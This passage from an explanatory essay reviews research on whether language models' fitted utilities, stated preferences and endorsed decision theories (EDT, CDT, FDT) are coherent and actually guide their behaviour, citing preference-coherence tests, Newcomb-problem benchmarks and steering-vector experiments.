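A model's answers can also depend on how a question is worded. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) cites studies in which models' answers to psychological questionnaires shifted with the language, the order of the questions and the answer options. Forced choices seem to be more stable. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were similar across seven languages and after changes to punctuation, phrasing and labels. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* argues that the context in which people use a model can still change its preferences.

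Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested coherence differently in *Incoherent Values?*, by making an outcome gradually better. To invent an example, a rare frog might survive in one pond, in several ponds or throughout its old range. A model that prefers the frog's survival in one pond to some other outcome should also prefer its survival in several ponds to that outcome.

In one test, models compared seven versions of each of 100 outcomes with one another and with 30 other statements. When choosing between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared the outcome with the other statements, the rate at which they chose it rose or stayed level at every step as the versions improved in only 59.5% of cases, with averages for individual models ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%.

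Coherence also didn't increase steadily with size across three GPT-5.4 models. The last two columns give the share of cases with a statistically reliable trend across the seven versions.

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Reliable trend, no reasoning | Reliable trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
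| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent, but part of the gain may come from models responding less to the improvements. A model whose choices don't respond to them at all also passes the main test, so one that rejected all seven versions every time would get a perfect score. The table shows that reasoning made reliable trends less common in all three models.

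The test is also strict, since one small dip in seven versions counts as a failure. The choices mostly moved in an orderly way, and the version of an outcome helped to predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held back. So the study shows that a utility function can predict a fixed list of choices well and still describe poorly how choices change when the outcomes change slightly, not that the models choose at random.

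### Preferences that don't motivate

If fitted utilities describe a model's goals, they should help explain more than its forced choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translate from Chinese. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promise.

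A model might, for example, write one essay for an outcome it had ranked high and another for an outcome it had ranked low. The judges preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what we would expect by chance. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

The models did better work when the prompt stressed the importance of performing well. The judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. When success would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the model's work over work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

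The experiment should trouble anyone who thinks utilities are psychologically real, because a desire usually affects what an agent does as well as how it answers questions about that desire. The models may want the high-ranked outcomes but not believe that extra effort would help bring them about, in which case the failure is in the planner. Their response to harmful outcomes makes this explanation harder to maintain, unless that response is only a trained reluctance to help with harmful things.

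The gap may depend on the kind of behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, compared models' preferences with several of their behaviours. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, preferences matched the models' donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. This is not surprising, since advice about donations is closer to a stated preference than the quality of a translation is.

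### Rewards inferred from trained models

Other researchers infer a reward function from how training changed a language model. *IR³* (2026) compares a model before and after training on human feedback. It assumes that training multiplied each response's probability by an amount that grows exponentially with the response's reward. In a made-up example, training raises the probability of one response from 10% to 40% and lowers another's from 20% to 10%. Their rewards are then ln 4 and ln 1/2, each plus the same constant, so the first response's reward is about 2.1 higher.

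*IR³* acknowledges that several reward functions can lead to the same policy. A further problem is that some reward function of this kind fits *any* change in the probabilities, provided no response goes from impossible to possible. If training had damaged the model and made it repeat itself, the formula would assign high rewards to repetition. The inferred rewards may help engineers find out what training encouraged, but they can't show that the model now has a goal.

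*Beyond Imitation* (2025) infers rewards from a model trained to copy expert responses. It assumes a form of noisy rationality in which the logarithm of each word's probability equals the word's reward plus a potential-shaping term. Over a whole response, the shaping terms cancel except at the beginning and end, so total reward ranks complete responses to the same prompt by how likely the model is to produce them. The inferred reward is useful for further training, but it is close to the greedy pair's reward function, which also copies the policy.

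*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests a way to make the assumption about the planner more visible. Psychologists have models of how people infer each other's goals from what they say and do. Researchers could use these models to check how much inferred rewards depend on assumptions about how an agent thinks. If the rewards changed greatly, researchers would have good reason not to rely on any one answer.

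### What models endorse and how they act

Newcomb-like problems are useful for studying a model's supposition rule. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of such questions, now known as DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks results on it, the dataset has 407 questions about ability, which have correct answers, and 130 about attitude, which don't. Random guessing would get about 40% of the ability questions right.

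*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both kinds. One ability question is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask when she faces Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An evidential agent has reason to wear one but a causal agent doesn't, just as only the evidential agent would pay not to look inside the opaque box in the original problem. Someone can work out what each theory implies here without deciding which is correct. One attitude question is what an agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself.

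In the original results, models that did better on the ability questions also tended to give more answers that agreed with EDT. This correlation doesn't show that EDT is correct. Better models may have absorbed more of the writing that defends one-boxing, or the training that improved their reasoning may also have changed their attitudes. The models were also much weaker than those of 2026.

*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal test of more recent models from early 2026, found that they still generally took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. ("Thirder" refers to their answer to a separate puzzle about probability.) FDT also recommends one-boxing and smoking, whereas CDT recommends taking both boxes and EDT is usually interpreted as recommending against smoking. But many people share both intuitions without following any theory,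 and both problems are widely discussed online, so the models may be repeating familiar answers.

In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 trials when asked directly which decision theory is correct. But a language model could endorse FDT and still defect against a copy of itself, just as a human two-boxer can explain FDT without following it. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, jacktlab points out that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual reasons, and that changes in wording might change its answer.

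*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* comes closer to testing how models act. It reports that telling models how similar they are to each other can lead them to cooperate. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time.

Cooperation of this kind has two explanations. A model may treat similarity as evidence that its partner will choose as it does, which would suggest something like EDT. Or it may care more about models that resemble it, so that its utility function explains the cooperation. As with Twinky and her clone, we could try to separate these explanations by telling the model that its partner has already cooperated. A selfish evidential agent would then defect, while a model that cares enough about its partner would still cooperate. An updateless agent might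 cooperate too, so we would need further problems to identify the model's decision theory.

### Changing one part and checking the other

One could test whether a model's preferences and decision theory are independent by changing its preferences and checking that its decision theory stayed the same, then doing the reverse. Mazeika and colleagues came closest to the first half of this test when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to adopt the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. After training, 90.6% of the model's choices matched the assembly's, up from 73.2%.

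Mazeika and colleagues also measured how often the model gave the answer with the highest fitted utility when it could respond freely, for example when they asked which painting it would save from a fire. This happened 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% afterwards. The share was low to begin with and fell by almost a fifth, although they say the model's use of its utilities was mostly preserved. We also can't tell from this measure whether the model's evaluation or supposition rule changed.

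Attempts to change a model's decision theory can easily change what the model wants as well. A *steering vector* is a pattern that researchers add to a network's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for producing examples of one-boxing and two-boxing. The instructions describe a one-boxer as someone who trusts predictive systems and cares about long-term outcomes, and a two-boxer as someone who prioritizes immediate rewards. If a vector based on these examples made a model take one box, we couldn't tell whether it had changed the model's supposition rule, its patience or its opinion of the predictor.

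The experiment with Kimi came closer to the second half of the test. Training in prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself made the model more favourable to CDT. Before the training, its alternatives had mostly been FDT and updateless theories. But the training could also have made the model care less about the other player, or led it to endorse a theory that justified its new behaviour.

None of these studies changed either a language model's decision theory or its utility function and then measured both. Researchers could combine their methods by fitting Kimi's utilities before and after its training in prisoner's dilemmas, and by giving Llama the DTBench questions before and after rewriting its preferences. If Kimi's verdict on CDT changed while its fitted utilities stayed the same, we would have some evidence that the two can vary independently. We would still need to check that Kimi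 acts on its verdict, and that the utilities describe what it pursues outside the questionnaire.
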